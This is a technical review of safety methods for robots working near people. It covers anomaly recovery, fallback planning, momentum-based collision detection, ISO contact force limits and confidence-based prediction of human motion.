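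A robot that tracks people better can work closer to them. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) describes methods that compute every position the robot and the person could reach, and stop the robot before the two regions can meet. With these methods, the robot can keep working with a person about 0.2 metres away if it can measure the person's posture continuously.

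### A pause, a small movement and a reset

Studies of detectors often don't cover what the robot should do after an alarm, but *Reliable Robotic Task Execution in the Face of Anomalies* (Santhanam, Mitrevski and colleagues, 2025) tests this. Its detector compares features of each wrist-camera image with those from normal runs and raises an alarm if even the closest match is too different. The detector doesn't predict anything, but a prediction-error alarm could trigger the same recovery routine.

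The robot first pauses for four or five seconds, in case the cause goes away by itself. If the alarm persists, the robot shifts its arm by about 2 centimetres. This gives the camera a slightly different view, which can clear a false alarm that would otherwise recur on every check. If the alarm still persists, the robot returns to a starting position and tries again. It picks this position from a statistical model of starting positions that led to success.

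The researchers tested the routine on two arms with different policies. They covered the camera or the target, moved the bowl, or started the arm where it couldn't see the door handle:

| Task | No anomalies introduced | Anomalies, no recovery | Anomalies, with recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a door handle (Kinova Gen3) | 64% of 25 runs | 0% of 20 runs | 75% of 20 runs |
| Putting an object in a bowl (xArm 6) | 56% of 25 runs | 48% of 25 runs | 60% of 25 runs |

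The improvement on the door handle task is too large to be due to chance, but the improvement on the bowl task was only three runs and could easily be. Resetting worked best on both tasks. On the door handle task, 3 of 48 pauses led to success, compared with 3 of 45 small movements and 9 of 42 resets. Some of these attempts followed false alarms, often caused by the arm's own movement blurring the image. On a separate set of images, the detector caught 82 percent of the anomalous frames, but about a quarter of its alarms were false.

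With recovery, both robots did slightly better than in the runs without introduced anomalies. This may be chance, or the resets may have given the policies a second try at mistakes of their own. A robot that restarted at fixed intervals, without a detector, would have been a useful comparison. (*Body and Soul* includes a similar one, in which the software periodically repeats the original instruction.)

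These figures measure finished tasks, not injuries, and the routine would need changes before it could run near people. After an alarm, the robot waits five seconds and, if the anomaly is still there, starts moving its arm, even if the anomaly is a hand in front of the gripper. A separate check should confirm that the path is clear before any movement. The detector also missed some collisions with the door handle, which caused most of the remaining failures in that task.

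### Fallbacks prepared in advance

A reset works only if the robot can still reach a safe position. Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023), in *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, make sure of this before any alarm occurs. Their controller uses model predictive control (MPC), which plans several steps ahead, carries out only the first step and then plans again.

At every step it computes two plans. One continues the task. The other is a fallback that ends in a recovery set, a group of states in which the robot can stay safe without the learned vision system. A drone that has landed in a field, for example, no longer needs to detect obstacles. The two plans must satisfy

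$$u_t = u_t^F \qquad \text{and} \qquad \mathcal{R}_{T+1} \subseteq \mathcal{X}_R$$

where $u_t$ and $u_t^F$ are the first actions of the task plan and the fallback, $\mathcal{R}_{T+1}$ contains every state the robot could be in after $T+1$ steps of the fallback, and $\mathcal{X}_R$ is the recovery set. $\mathcal{R}_{T+1}$ allows for disturbances such as wind and for normal errors in the estimated position. Because both plans begin with the same action, the robot can take that action and still follow the rest of the fallback if an alarm comes at the next step. When no safe fallback fits the intended movement, the controller has to change the movement.

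In one simulation, a drone had to cross a road where it was not allowed to land. It kept a landing site on the near side within reach, slowed down, and switched to a site on the far side once it could cross safely. A comparison drone looked for a fallback only after its vision had failed, and it crash-landed on the road. In another simulation, the drone was already coming in to land, and the safe response to losing its vision was to climb away. Both simulations assumed a perfect alarm.

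A third simulation used a real detector, based on the reconstruction error of camera images. An aircraft taxied along a runway, guided by a network that had been trained only on clear mornings, and braked to a stop if bad weather triggered the alarm. Sinha and colleagues calibrated the alarm on 100 runs that included vision faults. These recorded faults allowed them to limit missed detections, which normal runs alone cannot do. If the weather conditions stay as varied as in calibration, the chance that the aircraft remains safe for the whole run is at least

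$$1 - \delta - \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}| + 1}$$

where $\delta$ is a risk level set by the designer and $|\mathcal{A}|$ the number of recorded faults. To keep the total risk at 10 percent, the designer needs at least ten faults, or the alarm has to go off every time. With this setting, no aircraft left the runway in the tests. More than 80 percent of those that stopped would have failed if they had continued, so up to a fifth of the stops were unnecessary. The framework has no way to return to normal operation after a stop.

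*Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (2024) extends the idea to slower decisions. A fast detector raises the alarm, and a large language model then selects a fallback. Until it does, the controller keeps the robot in a position to carry out any of the available fallbacks. This requires a known upper limit on the model's response time. It would be hard for a drone in a strong wind to keep its fallbacks available during a 14-second wait, like the one Agia measured with GPT-4o.

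### Avoiding what the model does not know

The planner by Sinha and colleagues needs equations for how the robot moves. No such equations exist for a toppling stack of blocks seen through a camera, so *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) uses a world model instead. The method checks every action before the robot carries it out, not only after an alarm, and replaces any action that looks dangerous.

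The check relies on a learned safety value $V$. Let $z$ be the compressed state and $\ell(z)$ a safety margin that is negative when the robot has failed. Leaving out a discount factor used in training,

$$V(z) = \min\left\{\ell(z),\; \max_a V(z')\right\}$$

where $z'$ is the predicted state after action $a$. $V$ is the lowest margin the robot would pass through if it acted as safely as possible from now on. If $V$ stays above a small limit after the planned action, the action goes ahead. Otherwise the robot takes the action with the highest predicted $V$.

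This fails when the world model predicts a safe outcome for something it has never encountered. In a simple example by Seo and colleagues, the training data contained no car entering a forbidden zone. When the model had to predict this, the car jumped out of the zone and reappeared somewhere safe. They therefore treat high uncertainty as another kind of failure and replace $\ell(z)$ with

$$\min\left\{\ell(z),\; \kappa(\epsilon - u)\right\}$$

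Here $u$ measures how much an ensemble of predictors disagrees, after subtracting the randomness that each one predicts. The threshold $\epsilon$ comes from held-out runs, and $\kappa$ is a scaling constant. Once $u$ exceeds $\epsilon$, the margin is negative and the filter steers the robot away.

They tested the filter on a simulated arm that pulls the middle block out of a stack of three, from 1,000 starting positions:

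| What the filter avoids | Success | Failure | Ran out of time | Actions replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no filter) | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Known failures | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| Known failures and high $u$ | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| Known failures and high ensemble variance | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

The last filter uses the variance of the predictions without separating out randomness. It had the fewest failures, but mostly because the robot often did not finish. Seo and colleagues also tried their own filter on a real arm playing Jenga. They replayed 50 recorded sequences of commands that had toppled the tower, and the tower fell less often with their filter than with one that ignored uncertainty.

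One simulated run in five still failed, and Seo and colleagues do not claim a guarantee for the whole system. They also assume that the robot starts in a familiar, safe state and that no unknown disturbance, such as a person reaching into the workspace, appears while it works. A separate monitor has to handle such disturbances, because the filter can only make the arm less likely to create an unfamiliar situation itself.

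### Asking a person for help

When the robot has no good action left, a person can take over. *Model-Based Runtime Monitoring with Interactive Imitation Learning* (Liu, Dass and colleagues, 2023) describes an early version of this, which uses a learned dynamics model to simulate 200 possible futures, each ten steps long. The software requests supervision if those futures look unfamiliar, or if a classifier predicts failure in at least five of the last ten states. The classifier learns from the moments just before people intervened in earlier runs, so collecting examples doesn't require letting the robot fail.

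After three rounds of use and retraining, the robot and its supervisor together packed coffee pods successfully in 92.5 percent of runs, compared with 57.5 percent for an earlier method called ThriftyDAgger. On a gear assembly task, the figures were 82.9 and 70 percent. Only one person supervised each task, so the results may depend on that person's skill. The tasks were also slow enough that mistakes were fairly easy to correct.

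In more recent work, the robot also takes account of what the helper did. Hasegawa, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *On-Demand Human Assistance for Task Continuation under Physical Action Failures*, give the example of a robot that keeps trying to grasp an object that has already fallen off the table. In their system, the robot calls a remote operator, who steers it to fix the problem and then describes the outcome in ordinary language. A language model uses the description to update the plan, because the software might otherwise continue from a situation that no longer exists.

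A robot's request for help has to be clear. *Toward Human-in-the-Loop Robot Failure Recovery* (2026) reports an online game in which 70 people tried to act on a robot's requests for help in 560 trials. Novices did better with requests written by language models than with those written by people. Experts still did better than novices, so a request that is clear to an expert may not be enough for a novice.

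An operator needs time to understand even a good request to take control. If this takes five seconds, an arm moving at only 0.1 metres per second travels half a metre in the meantime. The robot therefore needs a safe way to wait, and a time limit after which it stops trying to hand over control.

### When stopping causes harm

Holding still is a poor response if the arm has trapped someone. A power cut can make this worse, because the brakes then lock the joints around the person. The telepresence robot described above has a second, software-based stop for its arms. This stop keeps the motors on and holds the arms in position, but a helper can press a button on an arm and move it by hand. A robot that can trap people should have a function like this, and a manual brake release in case the power is off. Backing away automatically can free the person sooner if the robot can determine which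 direction relieves the pressure.

A suspended load needs support during and after the stop. *Physical AI* warns that removing power may release the load. The arm should have brakes that engage when the power fails, and the gripper should stay closed without electricity, for example with a spring. If the motors still work, the robot can come to a controlled stop and lower the load onto a surface it has checked is clear.

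Flying and balancing robots have to keep moving, or at least keep correcting their posture. After an alarm, a drone can make a planned landing or climb to open air. A legged robot that freezes in mid-stride may fall over. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) describes a humanoid that instead comes to a controlled halt and stays standing with its motors on, and tentatively compares this with a category 1 stop. Category 2 seems a better match because the robot needs power to stay standing, but the classification depends on what its internal controller does after the halt.

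If an alarm goes off while a person is handing the robot a cup, the safe action changes within a second. While the person is still holding the cup, the robot can open its fingers and keep still. Once the person has let go, the robot has to keep its grip or the cup will fall. When it gives the cup back, it should loosen its fingers only after its force sensors show that the person is carrying the weight. If the person steps away, it can put the cup on the table. The robot therefore has to determine who is holding the cup before it chooses a fallback. If its sensor readings conflict, keeping a gentle grip and calling someone is probably best.

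For higher-stakes tasks, such as lifting a patient from a bed into a wheelchair, *ARC-2* (2026) proposes a gradual sequence. The robot switches to a restricted mode with defined safety margins and tries to hand over control. If the handover takes too long, it makes a category 1 or 2 stop. Breaking a hard safety limit may still trigger an immediate category 0 stop, whatever the robot is doing. When the robot is holding a patient, that rule is acceptable only if the brakes can hold the patient's weight without power and staff can lower the patient by hand.

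## Detecting unexpected contact between robot and person

Collision detection is the best-established use of prediction error as a safety trigger, and it works without a learned model. A robot arm's control software calculates the torque (turning force) each joint should need for the current movement and subtracts it from the torque actually applied. Any remainder should come from an outside force, such as contact with a person. *Robot Collisions* (Haddadin, De Luca and Albu-Schäffer, 2017), a survey of these methods, reports that two commercial robots, KUKA's LBR iiwa and the Franka Emika arm, use them.

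The idea came from research on broken motors. De Luca's lecture slides, *Detection and isolation of robot actuation faults (and collisions)*, use the same calculation to detect a motor that has lost half its power and an arm that has hit something. Cameras can help an arm avoid people, but Haddadin and colleagues consider it practically impossible to rule out every collision, because people can move about ten times as fast as a typical arm with high gear ratios.

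### Why the calculation uses momentum

For an arm with several joints, the equation of motion is

$$M(q)\ddot{q} + C(q,\dot{q})\dot{q} + g(q) = \tau_m + \tau_{ext}$$

Here $q$ is the list of joint angles, $\dot{q}$ their speeds and $\ddot{q}$ their accelerations. $M(q)$ is the inertia matrix, which describes how hard the arm is to accelerate in its current posture. $C(q,\dot{q})\dot{q}$ is the centrifugal and Coriolis torques that moving joints exert on one another, and $g(q)$ is the torques due to gravity. The right side contains the motor torque $\tau_m$ and the outside torque $\tau_{ext}$. The equation leaves out friction for now.

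The obvious method is to solve for $\tau_{ext}$, but this requires the acceleration, and most arms measure only joint angles. Software can calculate acceleration from three successive angles, but this magnifies small measurement errors. If a sensor takes 1,000 readings a second, each wrong by up to 0.00001 radians, the calculated acceleration can be wrong by 40 radians per second squared. For a joint with an inertia of 0.5 kg m², that is a torque error of 20 newton-metres, which is more torque than many collisions would cause. Filtering reduces the error but delays the signal.

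The generalised-momentum observer avoids the problem by tracking the momentum $p = M(q)\dot{q}$, which depends only on angles and speeds. Its rate of change is $\dot{p} = M\ddot{q} + \dot{M}\dot{q}$. Substituting the equation of motion for $M\ddot{q}$, and using the identity $\dot{M} = C + C^\top$, gives

$$\dot{p} = \tau_m + \tau_{ext} + C^\top\dot{q} - g$$

The acceleration has disappeared. The software now keeps a running prediction $\hat{p}$ of the momentum, starting from the true value, and compares it with the measured momentum:

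$$\dot{\hat{p}} = \tau_m + C^\top\dot{q} - g + r, \qquad r = K(p - \hat{p})$$

$K$ holds one positive gain per joint, and $r$ is the residual, or prediction error, in units of torque. Adding $r$ to the prediction makes $\hat{p}$ follow the real momentum, so that $r$ settles at the size of the outside torque instead of growing for as long as the contact lasts. If the model is exact, subtracting the two rates of change leaves

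$$\dot{r} = K(\tau_{ext} - r)$$

So each joint's residual approaches the outside torque on that joint with a time constant of $1/K$. The software integrates torques over time instead of differentiating speeds. With the same sensor errors as before and a gain $K$ of 50 per second, errors in the speed measurement add at most 0.5 newton-metres of error to the residual $r$.

A simpler observer tracks the arm's energy instead. It can't detect someone pushing on a stationary arm, because a force does no work on something that isn't moving. In one test by Haddadin and colleagues, the observer failed to register a strong force on a resting arm.

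### A push on one joint

In a made-up example, a robot arm has a single joint that swings horizontally, so gravity exerts no torque about the joint. The arm has an inertia of 0.5 kg m² and turns at 2 radians per second, so its angular momentum is 1.0 kg m²/s. Friction is negligible, so the motor torque is zero. A person's hand then pushes against the arm with 20 newtons, 0.4 metres from the joint. The push opposes the motion, so the external torque is $-8$ newton-metres.

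The gain is 50 per second, and the software runs once a millisecond. After the first millisecond, the momentum has fallen by 0.008 to 0.992, while the prediction is still 1.0. The residual is $50 \times (0.992 - 1.0) = -0.4$ newton-metres. After the second millisecond, the momentum is 0.984 and the first residual has lowered the prediction to 0.9996, so the residual is now $-0.78$. With an alarm threshold of 4 newton-metres in either direction, the alarm goes off after 14 milliseconds. By then the contact point, which started at 0.8 metres per second, has moved about 11 millimetres.

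A push of 12 newtons would trigger the alarm after 35 milliseconds, but a push of 5 newtons would never trigger it because it produces only 2 newton-metres of torque.

Halving the gain from 50 to 25 would double the 14-millisecond delay, so designers want the gain as high as possible. In an idealised simulation of an arm hitting a head, Haddadin and colleagues needed a gain of at least 500 for an almost immediate response. On the real arm, noise, model errors and communication delays limited the gain to between 25 and 75.

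Measuring acceleration directly can also reduce the delay. In *Fast Contact Detection via Fusion of Joint and Inertial Sensors*, Mohammad, Piosik and colleagues (2025) attached one cheap unit containing an accelerometer and a gyroscope to a parallel robot, a machine in which several legs move one platform. They combined the unit's readings with the joint angles and solved the equation of motion for the external force. The method detected collisions and clamping within 3 to 39 milliseconds, up to 50 percent faster than a momentum observer. An ordinary arm would usually need several such units, because readings from one at the end are not enough to calculate the acceleration of every joint.

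An earlier test in *Towards Human-Robot Collaboration with Parallel Robots* (2023) used a momentum-type observer with a threshold of 12 newtons. A parallel robot moving at up to 0.9 metres per second hit or clamped a flexible traffic cone, and the observer detected the contacts after 9 to 58 milliseconds. A traffic cone tolerates impact better than a person does, but the results are useful for showing how much detection time can vary on the same machine, with the slowest detection taking about six times as long as the fastest.

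### What can look like a collision

An unmodelled payload produces a residual just as a push does. Haddadin and colleagues attached 2.4 kilograms to an arm without entering the weight in its controller. Their observer correctly estimated a downward force of about 23.5 newtons, but a collision alarm based on that estimate would have been false. In a handover, a one-kilogram flask held 0.8 metres from the shoulder joint adds 7.8 newton-metres of torque, nearly as much as the push in the example. The controller therefore has to update its payload value as the robot takes the weight.

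Friction is harder to correct because it changes with speed, load, temperature and time. Some arms have torque sensors on the output side of the gearbox, which exclude friction in the motor and gears from the calculation. *Adaptive Motion Planning via Contact-Based Intent Inference for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) notes that these sensors can also drift through wear and ageing. Cheaper arms estimate torque from the motor current, so any unmodelled friction appears in the residual.

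Fast movements enlarge the errors. Centrifugal and Coriolis torques grow with the square of speed, so a 5 percent error in those terms produces four times as much false torque when the speed doubles. Sensor filters also make the readings lag behind the arm's motion. In a simulation that tested one imperfection at a time, this lag and a delay in the torque reading distorted the residual most.

A motor that delivers 8 newton-metres less than commanded produces the same residual as a hand pushing back with 8 newton-metres, so the robot may be unable to tell a faulty motor from a person. Stopping is usually right in both cases, but retreating may not be if the motor is faulty.

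Haddadin and colleagues suggest setting the threshold by recording many contact-free movements, taking the largest residual and adding a margin. For their lightweight arm they used 5 percent of each joint's maximum torque, which caused no false alarms anywhere in the workspace. That is 9 newton-metres for the two joints nearest the base. A push must exceed 15 newtons to cross this threshold if it is 0.6 metres from one of these joints, and 90 newtons if it is 0.1 metres away.

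A high-pass filter removes slow changes, including most payload and friction errors, so the detection threshold can be lower. But it also removes the signal from steady pressure on a trapped hand. The survey therefore suggests running a slower estimate alongside the filtered one, and an arm that can trap people should use both.

### Learning how much torque to expect

The simplest data-driven alternative is to record the motor torques while the arm performs a movement once or several times without contact, then compare the torques in later runs with the recorded ones. Engineers call this a torque tube. The recorded torques already include the effect of friction, but the method only works while the arm repeats the same movement.

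A neural network trained on varied contact-free movements can generalize to new ones. It may also learn effects that are hard to write as equations. Examples from *FACTR 2* (2026) are dead zones, in which a small command produces no response, and torque ripple, a regular fluctuation in a motor's output.

Such a network can learn to treat the effects of contact as normal motion. If a hand slows the arm and the network receives the reduced speed as input, it may predict the torque that is normal for a slower arm, and the residual shrinks. *CoPRE* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by withholding the robot's three most recent states from the network. The network predicts the present torque from older states and from the commands, which still describe the intended movement. The software then gives less weight to joints whose predictions are usually poor, combines the residuals into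 an equivalent force at the end of the arm, and raises an alarm after three consecutive readings at or above the threshold.

*FWBC-VLA* (2026) describes a different precaution for a walking robot with arms. Two networks predict the arm torque 200 times a second. One receives no torque history, so a long contact is less likely to become part of its prediction. The researchers also removed known contact periods from the training data.

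Zhu and colleagues tested their detector on two arms without torque sensors, an inexpensive ARX L5 and the right arm of a Unitree G1 humanoid. Each arm pushed stacks of books 45 times, at 2 to 6 centimetres per second. These are the shares of pushes detected on the G1, with nine pushes for each force:

| Force needed to start the books sliding | Physics equations | Earlier learned method | CoPRE |
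|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 N | 22% | 0% | 56% |
| 2.5 N | 22% | 19% | 85% |
| 3.5 N | 56% | 0% | 85% |
| 4.5 N | 44% | 26% | 85% |
| 5.5 N | 67% | 37% | 100% |

Of all 45 pushes, CoPRE detected 82 percent, the physics equations 42 percent and the earlier learned method 16 percent. CoPRE also spent more time in false alarm during contact-free runs of the same movement, at 1.37 percent compared with 0.80 percent for the physics equations and 0.37 percent for the earlier method. At CoPRE's rate, an arm that moves throughout an eight-hour shift would spend more than six minutes in false alarm. The thresholds had been set to allow no more than 1 percent on the calibration recordings.

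On the ARX arm, CoPRE detected 74 percent of the pushes, and the other two methods detected none. For this arm, each method's threshold was the lowest that caused no false alarms in the calibration recordings, which included varied movements as well as the pushing motion. The other two methods' errors on the varied movements raised their thresholds above the signal from a light push.

The comparison is limited evidence in favour of learning. The physics method estimated acceleration from filtered speeds, a weakness that the momentum observer avoids. It used existing model parameters without fitting them to the individual robots, and had no joint friction values for the ARX arm. A well-calibrated momentum observer might have done much better. The G1 test also counted any alarm within half a second of the expected contact as a success. At 6 centimetres per second the arm moves 3 centimetres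 in that time, but at 1 metre per second it would move half a metre.

### From an alarm to a reaction

Haddadin and colleagues divide collision handling into seven phases: the period before contact, detection, isolation (locating the contact), identification (estimating the force), classification, reaction, and the decision about what to do afterwards.

The residuals contain some information about location. A force on the fourth link of an arm can't load joints 5, 6 and 7, which lie beyond it, so the furthest joint whose residual exceeds its threshold indicates which link was hit. In one experiment, a person blocked a moving arm by hitting its fourth link with a hand. The residuals of joints 2 and 4 crossed their thresholds, and the software identified the correct link. The residuals of joints 1 and 3 stayed below their thresholds because the force produced no torque about those joints' axes.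 If the force had produced no torque about the axis of joint 4, the software would have identified the wrong link.

To estimate the force $F$, the software uses

$$\tau_{ext} = J_c^\top F$$

where $J_c$, the contact Jacobian, depends on the arm's posture and the contact point. For a contact on the sixth link or beyond, six or more residuals are available. If the person pushes without twisting, these are normally enough to calculate the line along which the force acts. The line usually crosses the surface of the link at two points, one corresponding to a push and the other to a pull. With a one-kilogram weight placed at six positions on a stationary arm, the estimated position was wrong by 0.4 to 1.2 centimetres.

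Fewer joints react to a contact nearer the base, and some of its force does not show up in the residuals. *TATIC* (2026) reduces the number of unknowns by describing the contact position with one number, from 0 at the base end of the link to 1 at its tip, and treating the force as constant over a short period. Joint torques alone are not enough to tell several simultaneous contacts apart. This is a serious gap, because a hand trapped between two links presses on both.

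After detecting contact, the robot classifies it as accidental or intentional. An accidental impact often causes a sharp rise in torque, while someone guiding the arm usually pushes more gradually. However, a slow squeeze can produce torque much like that of guidance. *The path towards contact-based physical human-robot interaction* (2024) describes a system that compares readings from a force sensor at the end of the arm with motor currents. The robot stops after an accidental collision and yields to an intentional touch.

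Learned classifiers can also try to tell people from objects. *Multi-Class Human/Object Detection on Robot Manipulators using Proprioceptive Sensing* (2025) describes classifiers that distinguish people, soft objects and hard objects. It warns that a robot that mistakes a person for an object may fail to take the necessary precautions. A classifier can become less accurate when the robot's movements change. A design summarised in *Tactile Gesture Recognition with Built-in Joint Sensors for Industrial Robots* (2025) uses one model to estimate the external torque and another to classify the contact, so only the first needs retraining for new motions and speeds.

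A robot should stop as soon as it detects contact, and only then use a classifier to decide whether the person wanted to guide it. Stopping for an intentional touch causes only a short interruption, whereas a delay after an accidental collision could worsen an injury.

A reflex retreat may be better than stopping if the stopped arm would hold the person in place. The software infers the direction of the push from the signs of the residuals and moves the joints the same way. This works well for a single contact, but if a hand is trapped between two links, moving in the direction of the combined residual may relieve one side of the hand and squeeze the other.

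In compliant motion, the motors support the arm's weight but otherwise let the person push it aside. The parallel robot that hit the traffic cone responded similarly by setting its motor torques to zero. In *Collision Detection and Reaction* (2008), Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and colleagues tested several reactions on a lightweight arm and concluded that these reactions can contribute significantly to a person's safety during contact.

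How the robot should respond to contact depends on what the arm hit. In demonstrations by Zhu and colleagues, the arm backs away from an unexpected obstacle, marks its position on a map and tries to insert a book from a slightly different pose. That is sensible on a bookshelf, but if the obstacle was someone's hand, the robot should wait until the person has moved away.

### How much force is acceptable

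The standards for industrial robots allow some contact between people and moving robots under a method called power and force limiting. They distinguish two kinds of contact, which the consultancy IBF Solutions explains with examples. In quasi-static contact, the robot clamps a body part that can't move away, such as a hand. In transient contact, the robot only pushes a body part that can move aside, such as an upper arm.

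Contact limits cover both force and pressure. Force limits usually matter most for broad contact, as with a padded arm, and pressure limits for sharp edges. A force of 50 newtons spread over 5 square centimetres produces a pressure of 10 newtons per square centimetre. On an edge of 0.2 square centimetres, the same force produces 250 newtons per square centimetre. Joint residuals respond to the force but contain no information about the contact area, so a collision alarm based on them can't enforce a pressure limit.

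An annex to the 2016 technical specification ISO/TS 15066, *Robots and robotic devices — Collaborative robots*, lists limits for clamping and for brief impacts. For hands and fingers, the force limit is 140 newtons for clamping and 280 newtons for a brief impact. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2, *Robotics — Safety requirements*, took over most of the specification's requirements. It has its own annex of contact limits, which designers should now use, and another on checking an installation against them. All three annexes are informative, meaning they give guidance rather than requirements.

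The 2025 edition avoids the term "collaborative robot" because only a complete application can be tested and approved for collaboration. The same arm may be acceptable with a rubber gripper but dangerous with a screwdriver. ISO's *Robotics — Collaborative applications* (2023) describes how to measure force and pressure in contacts between robots and people with dedicated instruments.

### Why the alarm comes too late to prevent the touch

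A joint residual can rise only after something has touched the arm. In a crash test by Haddadin and colleagues, an arm hit a dummy's forehead at 2 metres per second. The contact lasted about 10 milliseconds, and the alarm came about 5 milliseconds after the force began to rise, partly because the flexible joints delayed the torque signal. In another test, where a person blocked the arm by hand, the arm took about 200 milliseconds to stop. If it took that long to stop after an impact like the one on the dummy, the impact would be over long before the arm stopped.

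The force of the first impact therefore depends mainly on the arm's speed, moving mass and padding. In the survey's simulation of a similar impact, the force reached about 500 newtons, well above even the 2016 limit for a brief impact on a hand. A faster detector would barely reduce that peak, so the designer has to limit the arm's speed to keep the first impact tolerable even if the arm doesn't react.

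Detection has a much larger effect on clamping, where the force keeps rising as long as the arm pushes. Suppose an arm presses a hand against a table at 0.1 metres per second, and the force rises by 50 newtons for every millimetre the arm moves. The force reaches 20 newtons after 0.4 millimetres. The alarm comes 14 milliseconds later, after another 1.4 millimetres, and the arm then brakes evenly to a stop in 20 milliseconds, which adds 1 millimetre. The total of 2.8 millimetres produces 140 newtons, which is the 2016 limit for a clamped hand. At twice the speed, with the same alarm delay and equally hard braking, the arm would travel 7.2 millimetres and the force would reach 360 newtons, well above the limit. To avoid the contact altogether, the robot has to sense the person, or predict where they will move, before they touch.

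## Detecting unexpected human behaviour and failed interactions

A person's behaviour is harder to predict than the motion of the robot's own arm. Engineers can model the arm using its measured inertia and friction, but no sensor detects a person's intentions, which can change halfway through a reach. Developers therefore start from a simple assumption about what the person is doing, such as walking to a known place or following the assembly plan. The prediction error then measures how poorly the person's current behaviour fits that assumption.

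What the software predicts depends on the task:

| Prediction | Sensor data | What counts as an error |
|---|---|---|
| Where a person will walk or reach | Positions from cameras or motion capture | A movement that was improbable for the person's supposed goal |
| Which assembly step comes next | Body posture, and the parts on the bench | Postures unlike those of the planned step |
| How hard a person will push on a shared object | Forces and torques at the robot's end of the object | The difference between the predicted and the measured push |
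| Where a person will look | Eye tracker | A gaze at something that people rarely look at during the task |

A person can cause a large prediction error without doing anything wrong, because the error measures how far the model's prediction was from what the person did. Someone who walks around a puddle that the cameras missed causes a large error, and so does someone who trips over a cable, but the robot should probably respond to them differently.

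### Bolts in an unplanned order

Schirmer, Kranz and colleagues (2023), in *Anomaly Detection for Dynamic Human-Robot Assembly*, studied a worker and a robot bolting an adapter plate to a gearbox. The robot puts the two heavy parts in place and holds the plate while the worker fits four bolts. Any bolt can come first, but the second has to be the one diagonally opposite, or the plate may jam. Either of the remaining two can come third, so 8 of the 24 possible orders are correct.

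Their detector learned only the planned order, one of the eight correct ones. Pose-estimation software turns each camera frame of the worker into 250 values. An LSTM autoencoder, which has a memory for sequences, reconstructs the frames of a step, and the detector classifies the step as an anomaly if the reconstruction error exceeds a threshold. Because it was not trained on the other seven correct orders, it would probably classify them as anomalies too.

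A second stage classifies these anomalies. Another camera locates the parts, and the software checks the current state of the assembly against a graph of all the permitted orders. It labels the anomaly "green" if the graph allows the step and "red" if not. Neither stops the robot. A screen marks the order as unplanned but valid, or warns of a possible mistake, and shows the worker how to continue. The worker can overrule a red warning, and the software saves that correction for retraining.

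The results are preliminary. Schirmer and colleagues trained the network on ten recordings of two of the bolting steps, with 30 frames per step, and tested it on 30 further samples. They call the results promising and write that the second stage can tell green anomalies from red ones and reduces false positives. False positives had reached 38 percent in an earlier LSTM autoencoder by other researchers, but Schirmer and colleagues give no rate for their second stage.

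This looks useful for quality control but weak as protection against injury. The software classifies a whole step at a time, so the plate could crush a finger before the step is scored. The graph also contains only bolt orders. A worker who leans into the robot's path while fitting the correct bolt might well cause a high reconstruction error, but the second stage would still mark the anomaly green.

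### Cups held in the wrong place

A failed interaction can show up in the robot's own sensors as well as on camera. Ribeiro and colleagues tested how much each source adds on their 72 cup handovers, 17 of which failed. Their detector, MADRI, uses a video network that they first trained to recognise seven actions, such as a handover or a placement. The network turns each clip into 768 numbers. MADRI can combine these with the robot's joint torques and gripper positions, and with a scene graph, which lists the people and objects in view and the relations between them.

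Ribeiro and colleagues compared four combinations of inputs on the videos that contained failures, except one whose robot log was missing. The torque data helped most. In one run the arm reached its joint limits, and the reconstruction error captured the prolonged strain more clearly with torque data than with video alone. The extra data also removed some false peaks from the video score. The scene graph made detection worse. The researchers attribute this to the software that generated the graphs, and add that the failures in their videos did not involve relations between objects.

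The method for setting the threshold would not work on a live robot. For each video, it scales the errors to lie between 0 and 1, tries every possible threshold and keeps the one with the best F1 score. Computing F1 requires labels that mark the abnormal clips, and the scaling requires the whole video, neither of which a robot has during a handover. A trouble-free handover would have no abnormal clips from which to compute F1, yet the scaling would still set its largest error to 1. The comparison used only videos with failures, so it gives no false alarm rate for complete normal handovers.

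The two-second clips would also delay any alarm, and the detector ran only on recordings, so it never stopped the robot. The torque result is still useful to designers because most collaborative arms already measure or estimate these torques to detect contact.

### A forecast that widens when it fails

Prediction error can also change the robot's movement continuously, without any alarm. Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) introduced this idea in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, for a small drone flying through a room where someone is walking. When the person stops behaving as predicted, the region where the person is predicted to go expands, and the drone keeps clear of more of the room.

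Their model treats the person as roughly efficient. It gives each possible action $u$ in position $x$ a value $Q(x,u)$, which is higher the more directly the action leads to the supposed goal, and predicts the action with probability

$$P(u \mid x) = \frac{e^{\beta Q(x,u)}}{\sum_{u'} e^{\beta Q(x,u')}}$$

With a large $\beta$, the model assigns nearly all the probability to the most direct step, while with $\beta$ near zero, every step is about equally likely. Other researchers call $\beta$ the person's rationality. Fisac and colleagues reinterpret it as confidence in the model, because a person who seems irrational may have a reason that the model doesn't include.

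The software does not fix $\beta$ in advance. It keeps a probability $b(\beta)$ for each of about ten values, and after every observed action multiplies each by how well that value predicted the action:

$$b_{t+1}(\beta) \propto P(u_t \mid x_t; \beta)\, b_t(\beta)$$

An invented example with two values of $\beta$, 10 (confident) and 0.05 (doubtful), shows how fast this works. A person is 5 metres from the goal and takes one-metre steps forwards, backwards, left or right. For each possible step, $Q$ is minus the total distance the person would walk to the goal by starting with that step. A step forwards has a probability of more than 99.99 percent with $\beta = 10$ and about 26 percent with $\beta = 0.05$. If the two values start out equally likely, one step forwards raises the probability of $\beta = 10$ to 79 percent, and a second raises it to 94 percent. Then the person steps to the left.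 That step had a probability of about 1 in 110,000 with $\beta = 10$ and about 1 in 4 with $\beta = 0.05$, so the probability of $\beta = 10$ falls below 0.1 percent.

One sidestep has undone the confidence, and the forecast for the next step changes from almost certainly forwards to roughly one chance in four for each direction. The planner rejects any point on the drone's path where the chance of a collision exceeds 1 percent, so it now has to avoid four places instead of one. (The full method also lets the probabilities drift back towards equality between observations, so old surprises gradually lose their weight.)

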